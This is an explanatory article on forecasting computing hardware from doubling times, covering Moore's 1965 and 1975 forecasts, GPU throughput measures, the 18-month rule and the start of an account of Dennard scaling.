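# Extrapolating hardware trends: transistor counts, GPU throughput and the limits of doubling-time forecasts

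## What is counted, and how a doubling time works

Hardware trend extrapolation means forecasting computing power from its past rate of growth. The forecaster picks a quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the number of calculations it can do per second, measures how long that quantity has taken to double, and assumes it will keep doubling at the same pace. The semiconductor industry has planned its research and investment around such forecasts for decades. The best known is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

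Much of the interest has since moved to the graphics processing unit, or GPU, the chip that does most of the computing for artificial intelligence. Published doubling times for GPUs differ widely. The research institute Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, puts the doubling time of GPU speed at 2.3 years in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find 1.43 years for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. They also calculate that Huang's law, a claim of much faster progress named after the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, implies a doubling every 0.8 years, a rate they consider inflated. Over a decade, a doubling time of 2.3 years produces about 20-fold growth, while one of 0.8 years produces almost 5,800-fold growth.

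These estimates draw on many of the same chips and largely on the manufacturers' own specifications. They differ because they measure different things, so using any of them requires knowing what a chip's "speed" is and how many versions of it there are.

### Transistors, dies and nodes

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch in which a voltage at one terminal turns the current between two others on or off. Circuits made of transistors store numbers and do arithmetic on them. Manufacturers print billions of transistors onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cut it into rectangular pieces called dies. The simplest packaged chips hold one die, but a modern GPU may hold several that work as one device.

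The transistor count therefore needs to be distinguished from transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,250 transistors on 12 square millimetres, or 188 per square millimetre. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator of 2026 has 336 billion transistors. Part of that rise came from packing transistors more tightly and part from using more silicon. The size of a single die is limited because the most advanced printing equipment can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, according to Epoch AI. Rubin exceeds this limit by joining two dies of about the maximum size, with two more for input and output. Adding a second die to the package doubles the transistor count without any improvement in manufacturing, so density is the better measure of how advanced a factory is.

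The industry labels each generation of manufacturing as a process node, such as 5 nm or 3 nm (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). The label once referred to a physical length on the chip but no longer does, so a move from 5 nm to 3 nm does not imply that density increases by a factor of (5/3)², or about 2.8.

### From transistors to speed

The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose chip in every computer. It has relatively few, powerful cores, each built to run its own sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many pieces of data at once. Nvidia and its rivals first designed GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits AI. Most of the work in AI is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), which breaks up into many multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time.

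Those numbers are usually floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation: some bits hold the digits and others hold the exponent. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, and FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second. A chip's peak throughput is the FLOP/s it could reach with every arithmetic unit busy, and it follows from a short multiplication. The top versions of Nvidia's H100, a GPU of 2022, have 16,896 ordinary 32-bit units, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. (The full die has 18,432. The surplus lets Nvidia switch off defective units and still sell the die.) Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock, which count as two operations, and the clock ticks up to about 1.98 billion times a second:

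16,896 × 2 × 1.98 billion ≈ 67 trillion FLOP/s

That is the 32-bit figure for the H100 in Epoch AI's chip table. But the table also lists the H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s, and both figures are correct.

The throughput figures differ in number format and in whether they use tensor cores. The number format is how many bits the chip uses to store each number and how it lays them out. FP64, FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are named for their number of bits. Shorter formats are less precise but need less storage and computation, which is why AI developers have been moving to them, according to the notes to Epoch AI's hardware database. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the throughput. A tensor core is Nvidia's name for a circuit that multiplies small matrices in a single instruction. Each tensor core in 2017 did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick, while an ordinary unit does one. The H100's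 990 trillion operations per second is its 16-bit speed on tensor cores.

The H100 is even faster with 8-bit whole numbers, reaching about 1,980 trillion operations a second. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference presentation, lists it at 4,000 trillion, but that figure relies on structured sparsity, a hardware feature that doubles peak throughput when two of every four values are zero. Figures without it are called "dense". The same chip's speed can therefore differ by a factor of sixty, depending on the calculation.

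Differences in the operation being counted are a nuisance when comparing two chips at one point in time, but they can determine the result when fitting a trend. A trend line that starts with a 32-bit figure for an old chip and ends with a sparse 8-bit figure for a new one rises partly because the chips improved and partly because the operation got easier. An AI developer whose model works just as well in 8 bits still benefits from the change, but a climate modeller who needs 64 bits does not.

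All of these are peak figures, which real programs fall well short of. Arithmetic units spend time waiting for data, and a GPU can hold its top clock speed only briefly before it gets too hot. Epoch AI cites estimates that training AI models uses between 20 and 70 percent of peak, and that common supercomputing work may use only 5 to 20 percent. Researchers use peak figures anyway because they exist for every chip, while no single benchmark covers GPUs from 2007 to 2025. The growth rate of peak throughput matches that of real programs as long as the share of peak they achieve stays constant. But if peak throughput rises 32-fold over ten years, doubling every two years, while that share falls from 40 to 20 percent, the throughput programs achieve rises only 16-fold, doubling every 2.5 years.

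### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

and its growth over one year, as a fraction, is

annual growth = 2^(1/T) − 1

With T = 2, this gives growth of 41 percent a year rather than 50 percent, because the second year's growth builds on the first year's.

| Doubling time T (years) | Annual growth | Growth over ten years |
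|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 138% | 5,793× |
| 1 | 100% | 1,024× |
| 1.5 | 59% | 102× |
| 2 | 41% | 32× |
| 2.3 | 35% | 20× |
| 3 | 26% | 10× |

A given change in the doubling time (left-hand column) has a larger effect on the ten-year total (right-hand column) when the doubling time is short. Lengthening the doubling time from 2 years to 2.3 reduces the total by about a third, while shortening it from 1 year to 0.8, a smaller change, multiplies the total by more than five.

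Given only a start and an end, the formula runs backwards: T = t / log₂(N(t)/N₀). Nvidia's claim of a 1,000-fold gain in eight years thus becomes 8 / log₂(1,000), or 0.8 years. This method depends entirely on the two chips at the ends. Researchers with more data prefer to use every chip, and for that they take logarithms, which turn the exponential curve into a straight line:

ln N(t) = ln N₀ + βt, where β = ln 2 / T

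Ordinary least squares finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points on this plot. Vertical distance on a logarithmic scale represents a ratio, so a chip twice as fast as the line predicts counts as much as one half as fast. The slope β gives the doubling time, ln 2 / β, and the annual growth, e^β − 1. Del Sozzo and colleagues applied this procedure to 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs. They estimated that 16-bit throughput grew 62.3 percent a year, which corresponds to a slope of 0.484 and gives the doubling time quoted above, 0.693 / 0.484 = 1.43 years.

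Now take two forecasters who agree on today's speed but believe in different doubling times, a and b. After t years their forecasts differ by the factor

2^(t/a − t/b)

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 has a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Over ten years, a doubling time of 1.43 years multiplies this by 127, which puts its 2035 successor at about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A doubling time of 2.3 years, Epoch AI's figure for 16-bit throughput, multiplies it by 20, which gives about 5.1 × 10¹⁶. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2^(6.99 − 4.35), or 6.3. After one year they are only 20 percent apart, which is hard to detect when new chips come out at irregular intervals and vary a good deal. After five years they differ by a factor of 2.5. A forecaster may therefore not learn for years that the chosen rate was wrong, and by then the error is large.

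When one quantity is the product of two others, the reciprocal of its doubling time is the sum of the reciprocals of theirs. If it is instead the ratio of two others, the denominator's reciprocal is subtracted from the numerator's. For example, if transistor density doubles every three years and the silicon area in a package doubles every six, the transistor count doubles every two years, because 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

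### Chips, speed, money and the world's total

When people say that "computing power" doubles every so many years, they may mean transistors per chip, speed per chip, speed per dollar, or the world's total computing capacity. All four have grown roughly exponentially for long stretches and look alike on a logarithmic chart, but they don't necessarily grow at the same rate.

Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors per chip. Designers may use extra transistors for arithmetic units, but they also use them for memory, which makes up much of a modern processor. Speed can still grow faster than the transistor count. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the number of transistors on AI chips doubled every 2.89 years, while their 32-bit throughput doubled every 2.3 years.

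Speed per dollar, or price-performance, is peak throughput divided by purchase price, so it grows more slowly than speed when prices rise. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that release prices of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 5.03 years. With 16-bit speed doubling every 1.43 years, speed per dollar doubled 1/1.43 − 1/5.03 = 0.50 times a year, or about once every two years. Their direct estimate of 40.8 percent growth a year agrees with this, although they could not find usable prices for roughly a third of the GPUs. Computing speed therefore grows considerably faster for a company that can fit only a fixed number of GPUs in its building than for one with a fixed budget, even if both buy from the same product line.

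The choice of number format can also change whether growth appears slower or faster than Moore's law. *Trends in GPU price-performance* analyzed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit throughput per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, somewhat slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. A co-author later wrote that this was the wrong series for modern AI because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter formats, and that effective growth was probably faster than Moore's law.

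Total compute is the number of chips times the speed of each, and it can grow much faster than either. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If speed per chip rises by 36 percent a year, which corresponds to Epoch's 2.3-year doubling time, the number of chips has to rise by about 84 percent a year. The nine-month doubling is therefore not evidence that each GPU gets twice as fast in that time. Growth in the number of chips depends on buyers' budgets, factory capacity and the electricity available.

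Quarterly sales are also a flow, as distinct from the stock of chips already installed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a cumulative total of more than 15 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that compares chips with the H100 by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. An H100 peaks at 1,980 trillion operations per second, so the total would be about 3 × 10²² per second if every chip ran at its peak all the time.

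Even for the world total, the growth rate depends on the unit. Epoch AI has also built an index of how much work chips can do when running finished AI models. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Capacity for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while capacity counted in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

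## Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965, Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until 1975, as it had in the industry's first few years. In 1975, he worked out what had caused the growth, judged that one of the causes was nearly exhausted, and forecast a slower doubling every two years, which is now called Moore's law. Both forecasts counted resistors, diodes and capacitors as well as transistors.

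### The cheapest number of components

Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when *Electronics* magazine asked him to predict the next ten years of the business. The integrated circuit, a set of components on a single piece of silicon, was a few years old and hard to sell. It cost much more than the same circuit wired from separate parts, so most buyers were military, as Moore recalled in *Moore’s Law at 40* (2006). Critics also doubted that anyone could make such circuits in quantity. Yield, the share of devices on a wafer that work, was 10 to 20 percent for single transistors. They argued that if each transistor had a one-in-five chance of working, all eight in a small circuit would work about once in 390,000 attempts (0.2⁸).

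Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the cost per component follows a U-shaped curve as the number of components on a chip rises. A small piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether the piece holds five components or ten, so at first the cost per component is almost inversely proportional to the number of components. But every added component is another chance for a defect to ruin the whole chip, and the price of the good chips has to cover the bad ones. Beyond a certain number, falling yield outweighs the saving. At any given time, therefore, one number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component.

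A simple formula, which is not Moore's own, reproduces the shape. Suppose a chip costs C to make, however many components it holds, and a chip with n components works with probability e^(−n/m), where a cleaner process has a larger m. Then

cost per working component = (C/n) · e^(n/m)

The cost per component is lowest when the number of components on a chip, n, equals m. Each component costs 1.9 times the minimum on a chip with a quarter of that number, and five times the minimum on a chip with four times that number. Because the cost rises so steeply above m, Moore expected that the most complex chip on sale would never be much more complex than the one with the lowest cost per component, as he explained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). This let him use a claim about cost to forecast what manufacturers would build.

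Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected this number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. He did not forecast speed or the maximum number of components that could fit on a chip regardless of cost.

### A line through five points

Moore derived the yearly doubling from a graph of five Fairchild devices. The earliest, for 1959, was the company's first planar transistor, a single component that he included because later chips used the same planar process. The next three were early integrated circuits, beginning with one that had four transistors and six resistors. The last was a circuit of about sixty components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but was not yet selling.

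The number of components per chip doubled six times in six years, from one in 1959 to about 64 in 1965. Ten more annual doublings would give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, in 1975. Moore called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

Moore had only six years of rough data from one company, which constrained that rate loosely. His cost estimates rise from ten components in 1962 to 50 in 1965, a doubling every 1.3 years. Ten more years at that pace would give about 11,000 components, a sixth of his forecast of 65,000. His 1970 figure of 1,000 doesn't fit yearly doubling either, since five doublings from 50 give 1,600. The estimates are rough readings from a cost graph, so 11,000 was not a better forecast than 65,000.

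Moore called his 1965 forecast "a wild extrapolation" in an interview with Courtland (2015), *The Law That's Not a Law*. In a 1997 interview, Gibbs's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said that precision had not mattered to his argument, which was that complex chips would become the cheapest way to buy electronics.

Moore also checked that 65,000 components were physically possible, which makes the 1965 article stronger than its graph alone. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, so the forecast didn't depend on smaller ones. At that spacing, 250,000 fit in a square inch, and 65,000 would take up about a quarter of a square inch on a wafer at least an inch across. He also argued that heat would not be a barrier, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. He found no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100 percent. Manufacturers had had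 little reason to improve yield while the package cost far more than the silicon inside.

Other experts were also making ten-year forecasts at the time. At a 1964 conference panel that Moore later described, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year (a logic gate is a small circuit that performs one logical step). Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on one wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that wafers would cost $10 each to make. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Moore had thought Haggerty the most perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but Haggerty's forecast turned out to be far too low, and the industry did reach Knowles's figure. An informed contemporary would have had trouble telling in advance which forecasts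 to trust, including Moore's own.

### What the industry had built by 1975

The most complex chip on Moore's updated graph was a memory that stored 16,384 bits in charge-coupled devices, or CCDs. A CCD holds each bit as a packet of electric charge and passes the packets along a row of electrodes. Moore counted this chip as 32,000 components, or two per bit, half the 65,000 he had forecast.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015), Moore later remarked that the decade had brought nine doublings instead of ten. The CCD would explain his count, since nine doublings from sixty components give about 31,000, although there is no record of him calculating it this way. Nine doublings in ten years is a doubling time of about 1.1 years instead of the forecast one year, a small error for a line drawn through five points.

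The agreement is less impressive given how Moore chose the chips. He plotted only the most complex circuits on the market, to show the frontier of what was economical to make. The management researcher Ethan Mollick points out in his history of the law (Mollick 2006) that the graph has no chips between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that hardly any product of those years had come close to the limit of what was possible. Leaving them out is defensible if the claim is about a frontier, but it hides the fact that for several years no product was on the line.

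Most readers saw a version of the graph that hid this choice. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore in 1968, reprinted it in *Science* in 1977 and used a simplified version in *Scientific American*. Moore's caption had referred to "complex integrated circuits", but the one in *Science* referred only to circuit complexity, as if the points represented chips in general. Mollick argues that these two articles led the public to believe in an unbroken, exact law.

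### Splitting the growth into its causes

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined the causes of the 65,000-fold growth that yearly doubling implies for 1959 to 1975, and could measure two of them.

The area of the most complex dies had grown about 20-fold, and the lines on a chip had shrunk from about 25 micrometres wide in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Halving the width of the lines and the spaces between them lets four times as many components fit into the same area, so this fivefold reduction alone raised density 25-fold. Moore fitted a trend line to his measurements, leaving out the 1959 transistor because its features were coarser than they needed to be. Over the full sixteen years from 1959 to 1975, the trend line gave a density increase of about 32-fold from finer features.

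Together these causes explain a factor of 20 × 32 = 640. Dividing 65,000 by 640 leaves about 100, which Moore attributed to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had found ways to remove the empty strips that kept neighbouring components from interfering, and the newer metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors packed more tightly.

Moore gave the factors in the second column below, and the other columns follow from them. Because the factors multiply together, the number of doublings in each can be added, and each cause's share of the growth is its share of the sixteen doublings.

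| Cause | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Share | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | 20× | 4.3 | 27% | 3.7 |
| Finer features | 32× | 5.0 | 31% | 3.2 |
| Cleverness | about 100× | 6.7 | 42% | 2.4 |
| All three | about 65,000× | 16 | 100% | 1.0 |

The cleverness figure is a remainder, so any error in the other numbers carries over into it. If Moore had used the 32,000 components he counted on the CCD instead of the 65,000 on his trend line, cleverness would have been about 50 rather than 100. The share of the two size factors would have risen only from 58 to 62 percent.

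He then considered how long each cause could last. Dies could keep growing as long as manufacturers kept reducing defects, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to this. Features were still far from the limits set by atoms. Experimental transistors less than a micrometre across already worked, which left room for at least as much shrinkage as the industry had achieved so far. But Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, because CCD memories had little empty space left to remove. They need no electrical contacts within the storage array, and their electrodes already sat as close together as the process allowed.

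Without cleverness, growth would come only from the two size factors, which at their past rates add 1/3.7 + 1/3.2 = 0.58 doublings a year, or one doubling every 1.7 years. Moore nevertheless forecast a doubling every two years. In 1995 he explained that the size factors had contributed more like 60 percent of past growth, but he didn't think the data were good enough to insist on that, so he called it half. Halving the rate of one doubling a year gave the two-year period in Moore's law. Mollick puts the size factors' share at a little over two-thirds, which does not match Moore's numbers.

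### When the slope changed

Moore forecast that growth would stay close to the old rate at first and slow to the new rate "by the end of the decade". He expected products he had seen at Intel to keep the industry on the old line for a few more years. The 16-kilobit CCD was already on the market, a 64-kilobit version was almost ready to announce, and Intel was working on a 256-kilobit one. (His 2006 account gives slightly different sizes.) He admitted in a 2003 conference talk, published as *Keynote Transcript*, that his data pointed to an immediate change. He added five years because of the chips in the laboratory.

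Those chips never reached the market. Engineers discovered that packaging materials gave off alpha particles, which could disturb the stored charge and erase bits at random. The fault also affected dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard type of computer memory, but CCDs were so sensitive to it that Intel used them to study the problem. Intel released no more CCD memories, and growth in the number of components per chip slowed at once.

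Moore's 1975 forecast had component counts doubling every year for roughly five years, then every two years. Starting from 32,768 components in 1975, that gives about 6 million by 1985, in line with the "several million components" he expected within ten years. Doubling every year for the whole decade would have given about 34 million, and doubling every two years about 1 million.

| Forecast or chip | Number in 1985 |
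|---|---|
| Doubling every year from 1975 | 34 million |
| Moore's forecast, slowing in 1980 | about 6 million |
| Size factors alone from 1975 (every 1.7 years) | 1.9 million |
| Doubling every two years from 1975 | 1.0 million |
| One-megabit DRAM, transistors only | 1.0 million |
| One-megabit DRAM, transistors and capacitors | 2.1 million |
| Intel 80386 processor, transistors | 275,000 |

Yearly doubling gives a figure 16 to 32 times too high for the one-megabit DRAM, which manufacturers were just introducing in 1985 and 1986. The range depends on what we count, because a DRAM stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor. Counting only the transistors puts the chip almost exactly on the two-year line. Counting both, as Moore's 1965 definition of a component requires, puts it close to the line for the size factors. Moore's published forecast was about three to six times too high,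 and nearly all of that error came from the five-year delay.

The 80386 processor had about a quarter of the transistors that doubling every two years predicts, but processors had never been on this line. Memory chips held more transistors than processors of the same date because a DRAM repeats one small cell and wastes little space. Processors still kept to the predicted rate of growth, doubling every 2.0 years from the 4004's 2,250 transistors in 1971 to the 80386's 275,000 in 1985.

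The 64-megabit DRAM, which Moore in 1995 expected to go on sale that year or the next, provides a longer test. Doubling every two years from the 1975 CCD would have given 34 million components by 1995. The DRAM had about 67 million transistors, or 134 million components counting the capacitors. The count with capacitors implies doubling every 1.67 years over the two decades, compared with the 1.72 years implied by the size factors. Moore concluded that in 1975 he should have trusted his data on both the rate and the date. His rounding had made the rate a little too slow, and he had relied on inside knowledge to date the change, which put it five years too late.

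Such a close match probably involves some luck. Features kept shrinking at almost exactly the old rate, but dies grew a little more slowly than before, and gains from clever design may have lasted longer than Moore expected. Mollick fitted a trend to 43 DRAMs from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. Smaller features alone would have doubled density only about every three years. If his fit is right, designers were still finding ways to pack memory cells more tightly.

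### Forecast or target

Many people have also attributed the law's success to the industry planning by it, and Moore sometimes agreed. He told Gibbs in 1997 that it had become in one respect "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and put in the effort. Ted Hoff takes a similar view in his *Moore's Law* retrospective on an engineering history site. He writes that Moore meant to make an observation, which then helped to set targets as people accepted it.

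Mollick describes how competition could force companies to keep up such a pace. By the late 1970s most of the industry was using similar processes to make the same few products, above all DRAMs. The first company to sell a new generation could raise its output, cut its costs and lower its prices before rivals arrived. In the 64-kilobit generation most American manufacturers tried new techniques and ran into delays. Japanese companies, helped by a government-backed research programme that ran from 1976 to 1979, improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years before the Americans. Mollick argues that in earlier years the American delays would have postponed the whole generation.

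This is good evidence that competition kept the pace up, but weaker evidence that the forecast did, since a company trying to beat its rivals to the next memory chip has reason to hurry without one. The trend did give companies a shared idea of the next step. Moore told Gibbs that once Japanese manufacturers saw memory capacity rising from one megabit to four, 16 and 64, they could "multiply by four as well as any of us", and for the first time knew where the industry was heading.

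The dates are also evidence against planning as an explanation for the early record. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the 1975 forecast. Mollick finds that the industry's pace became closely identified with Moore's law only by the mid-1980s, about a decade after growth slowed. If belief in the trend had been enough to sustain it, the yearly doubling should have continued, since it had just held for ten years.

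The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, later drew up roadmaps that called for a new generation of manufacturing every three years, each shrinking features to 0.7 of their previous size. Since 0.7² is about a half, each generation doubled density. This continued the historical trend, as Moore told developers in 1997, in another *Keynote Transcript*. But by 2003 companies were introducing new generations every two years. Moore thought that they had recognized the three-year rhythm and sped up to get ahead of one another. If he was right, publishing the trend led the industry to exceed it rather than just fulfill it, so a known trend can alter the growth rate a forecaster is trying to extend.

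Planning could not make every extrapolation come true either. Intel wanted its CCD memories to succeed, but alpha particles stopped them. Moore also observed in his 1975 paper that wafers had been growing about as fast as dies and could be expected to continue. A colleague later calculated that this trend implied 57-inch wafers by 2000. When Moore told the story in 2006 to show how ridiculous such extrapolation can be, the industry was using 12-inch wafers.

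Mollick also objects that the law looks accurate because people kept revising it. The objection has some merit. "About two years" is loose enough to cover a range of outcomes, and Moore attributed the popular 18-month version to an Intel colleague, David House, who was talking about processor performance. But Moore published the 1975 revision before growth slowed and gave a reason that others could check. He got the date of the slowdown wrong and the new rate nearly right, which is better than we would expect from the planning argument alone.

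From the mid-1980s the two explanations become hard to separate, because the industry was both following the trend and spending money to continue it. By 1995 Moore was most worried about cost, and he expected money rather than physics to set the pace of progress. A typical piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, a doubling roughly every three years. New factories were starting to cost more than $2 billion. Revenue could not keep up indefinitely, because on its existing growth curve the industry would account for 1 percent of world output by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century.

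## The 18-month rule and the end of rising clock speeds

The 18-month doubling that many people know as Moore's law came from David House, who ran Intel's microprocessor business. It referred to chip performance rather than transistor count, and it depended on transistors switching faster as they shrank. That gain mostly ended around 2005, and processor speed has since fallen far behind the 18-month rule.

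### Where the 18 months came from

House gave his account at an anniversary event for Moore's first forecast, and Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed the event. He said that doubling the transistor count every two years "wasn't very useful in selling microprocessors". The extra transistors let performance double about every 18 months, so Intel's marketing promoted that figure. People then repeated 18 months as the doubling time for transistor counts. Moore, who was on stage with House, agreed with this account.

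House didn't explain his arithmetic at the event, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a chip's performance is proportional to its number of transistors multiplied by its clock speed. Transistors that double every two years contribute half a doubling a year. An 18-month doubling time requires two-thirds of a doubling a year, so the clock has to supply the remaining sixth:

1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3

House's 18-month figure therefore requires clock speeds to double every six years. Moore said in 2003 that the industry had for many years halved the size of features on a chip about every six years, and a transistor half as long can switch about twice as fast. The historical rates thus match House's figure.

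In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi doubted that House's sum could be the origin of the 18-month figure, because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. But in his own data, the clock speed of desktop computers rose about fourfold in their first decade, doubling every five years. Even that slow rise, combined with Moore's two-year doubling, gives 17 months, so House's sum still works.

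The weaker assumption is that performance grows in proportion to the number of transistors. Tuomi found that the number of instructions Intel's processors could execute per second rose only about tenfold in the first ten years, doubling every three years or slightly more, and grew at about the same rate in the next ten. In 2003 Moore gave a much faster rate, a doubling roughly every 20 months since 1971. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Tuomi's trend includes the slower and cheaper versions of each processor, and counting instructions ignores how much each one does. Intel's processors went from handling four bits at a time in the 4004 to 32 in the 80386. Even at Moore's rate, performance grew 64-fold per decade, less than the 102-fold growth an 18-month doubling implies.

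A 2004 column in Microprocessor Report instead attributed the 18 months to people averaging Moore's original 12 months and his revised 24. The column offers no evidence for this, and House's first-hand account, which Moore confirmed, is more convincing. However, Tuomi traces the transistor version of the rule to the 1980s and the performance version to the early 1990s, the reverse of the order House remembered. House was speaking from memory decades later, and the misquoted transistor version may have reached print before his original statement about performance.

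### How the rule spread to transistors and prices

In his 1997 interview with Gibbs, Moore denied ever giving the 18-month figure. But in April 2002, Intel's own website stated that his original paper had predicted a doubling of transistors every 18 months. Moore repeated his denial at a conference in February 2003, as Kanellos (2003) reported for the technology news site CNET in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*.

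Tuomi collected many other examples, including a 2001 IBM press release that made the same claim about transistors. Contributors to the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's shared plan for future manufacturing, also defined Moore's law as a doubling of components every 18 months, yet they based their near-term processor forecasts on a doubling every three years. Over a decade, the first rate gives about 100-fold growth and the second about tenfold.

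Few people seem to have compared the 18-month figure with the data, even when both were on the same page. In *More on Moore's Law*, Brenner (2001) pointed out that a chart in *Physics Today* showed Intel's transistor counts doubling about every 26 months, above a caption that gave the growth as "a factor of four every three years", or a doubling every 18 months. A US government web page, *Extending Moore's Law*, credited the 1965 article with an 18-month doubling of "computer processing power, or the number of transistors", as if the two were the same. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* says that the industry at first used 18 months, but that the actual doubling time over 40 years was about 24 months.

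Others extended the rule to the price of computing. These versions could be right even though Moore never stated them, so each needs its own test:

| What doubles every 18 months, on this version | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|
| Transistors on an Intel processor | 24 months, 1971–2000 |
| Performance of an Intel processor | 20 months, 1971–2003 (Moore); over 36 months, 1971–1995 (Tuomi) |
| Computing per dollar, 1950s to 1980s | roughly 23 to 37 months |
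| Computing per dollar, desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 16 months on one estimate |

The price figures come from studies that Tuomi reviewed, in which economists estimated how fast prices fell after allowing for improvements in the machines. By the early 1990s most had found declines of 20 to 30 percent a year, which would halve prices in 37 to 23 months. (Tuomi gives 45 and 32 months, but those are the doubling times for growth of 20 and 30 percent. When a price falls 20 percent, the same money buys 25 percent more.) Desktop prices fell faster in the late 1990s. One estimate was 41 percent a year, which would halve prices in less than 18 months. Another economist, using a different method, estimated about 17 percent a year for nearly the same period. The price version of the rule may have been true for a few years, but the estimates differ too much to settle it.

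For transistors, Tuomi concluded that no version of Moore's law had ever been valid, including the two-year one. He fitted separate trends to successive groups of Intel processors and found doubling times of about 22, 33 and 54 months. But the 54-month figure misses Intel's move of some fast cache memory from separate chips onto the processor die. A version of the Celeron processor released in mid-1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and its successor a couple of months later had 19 million, mostly because of the added memory. From the 4004 in 1971 to the Pentium 4 in 2000, which had 42 million transistors, the count doubled every 24.5 months. Growth was irregular, but Tuomi's own endpoints support the two-year rate. An 18-month doubling would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.5 billion transistors, 35 times the actual number.

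### The Intel 4004 after 54 years

The difference between 18 and 24 months is easiest to see over a longer period. Intel usually rounds the 4004's 2,250 transistors to 2,300. From 1971 to 2025 is 54 years:

| Doubling time | Doublings | Transistors forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 27 | 2,300 × 2²⁷ ≈ 309 billion |
| 18 months | 36 | 2,300 × 2³⁶ ≈ 158 trillion |

The faster rate adds nine doublings, so its forecast is 2⁹, or 512, times as high. Starting from 2,250 transistors would lower both forecasts by 2 percent and leave the ratio unchanged.

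Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, one of the largest processors of 2025, has 208 billion transistors on two dies. That is about a third below the 24-month forecast, while the 18-month forecast is 760 times too high. A single die has 104 billion transistors, a third of the 24-month forecast. The 18-month forecast is 40 times too high even for Cerebras's 2024 processor, which is made from nearly a whole wafer and has 4 trillion transistors.

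The choice of starting point also matters. The 2004 column in Microprocessor Report started from 50 components, the number Moore considered cheapest in 1965, and projected 39 years ahead. Doubling every 12 months gave 27.4 trillion transistors for 2004, every 18 months gave 3.3 billion, and every 24 months gave 37 million. The column called the last figure "just about right" for an affordable processor. But Intel's latest laptop processor at the time had 170 million transistors, nearly five times as many. Its largest server processor had 592 million, which is proportionally closer to the 18-month forecast than to the 24-month one.

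From 50 components in 1965 to 592 million transistors in 2004, the average doubling time was 20 months. This doesn't vindicate the 18-month rule, because component counts doubled nearly every year in the first decade, which shortens the average. Anyone who used that average to forecast the years after 2004 would have been assuming the return of fast growth that had ended in 1975.

### Dennard scaling

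House's rule depended on clock speeds continuing to rise. They could rise because of a set of relationships that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. These describe what happens when a manufacturer divides every dimension of a transistor, and its operating voltage, by the same factor k.

**Area.** The length and width both fall by k, so each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area.

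**Delay.** A transistor switches the next one by charging its gate, the electrode that turns the current on or off. The gate stores charge in proportion to its capacitance, which depends on its area divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. The voltage also falls by k, so the charge needed falls by k². The current that supplies this charge depends on three things: the transistor's ratio of width to length, which stays the same; the gate's capacitance per unit area, which rises by k; and the square of the voltage, which falls by k². Current therefore falls by k. The switching time is the charge divided by the current:

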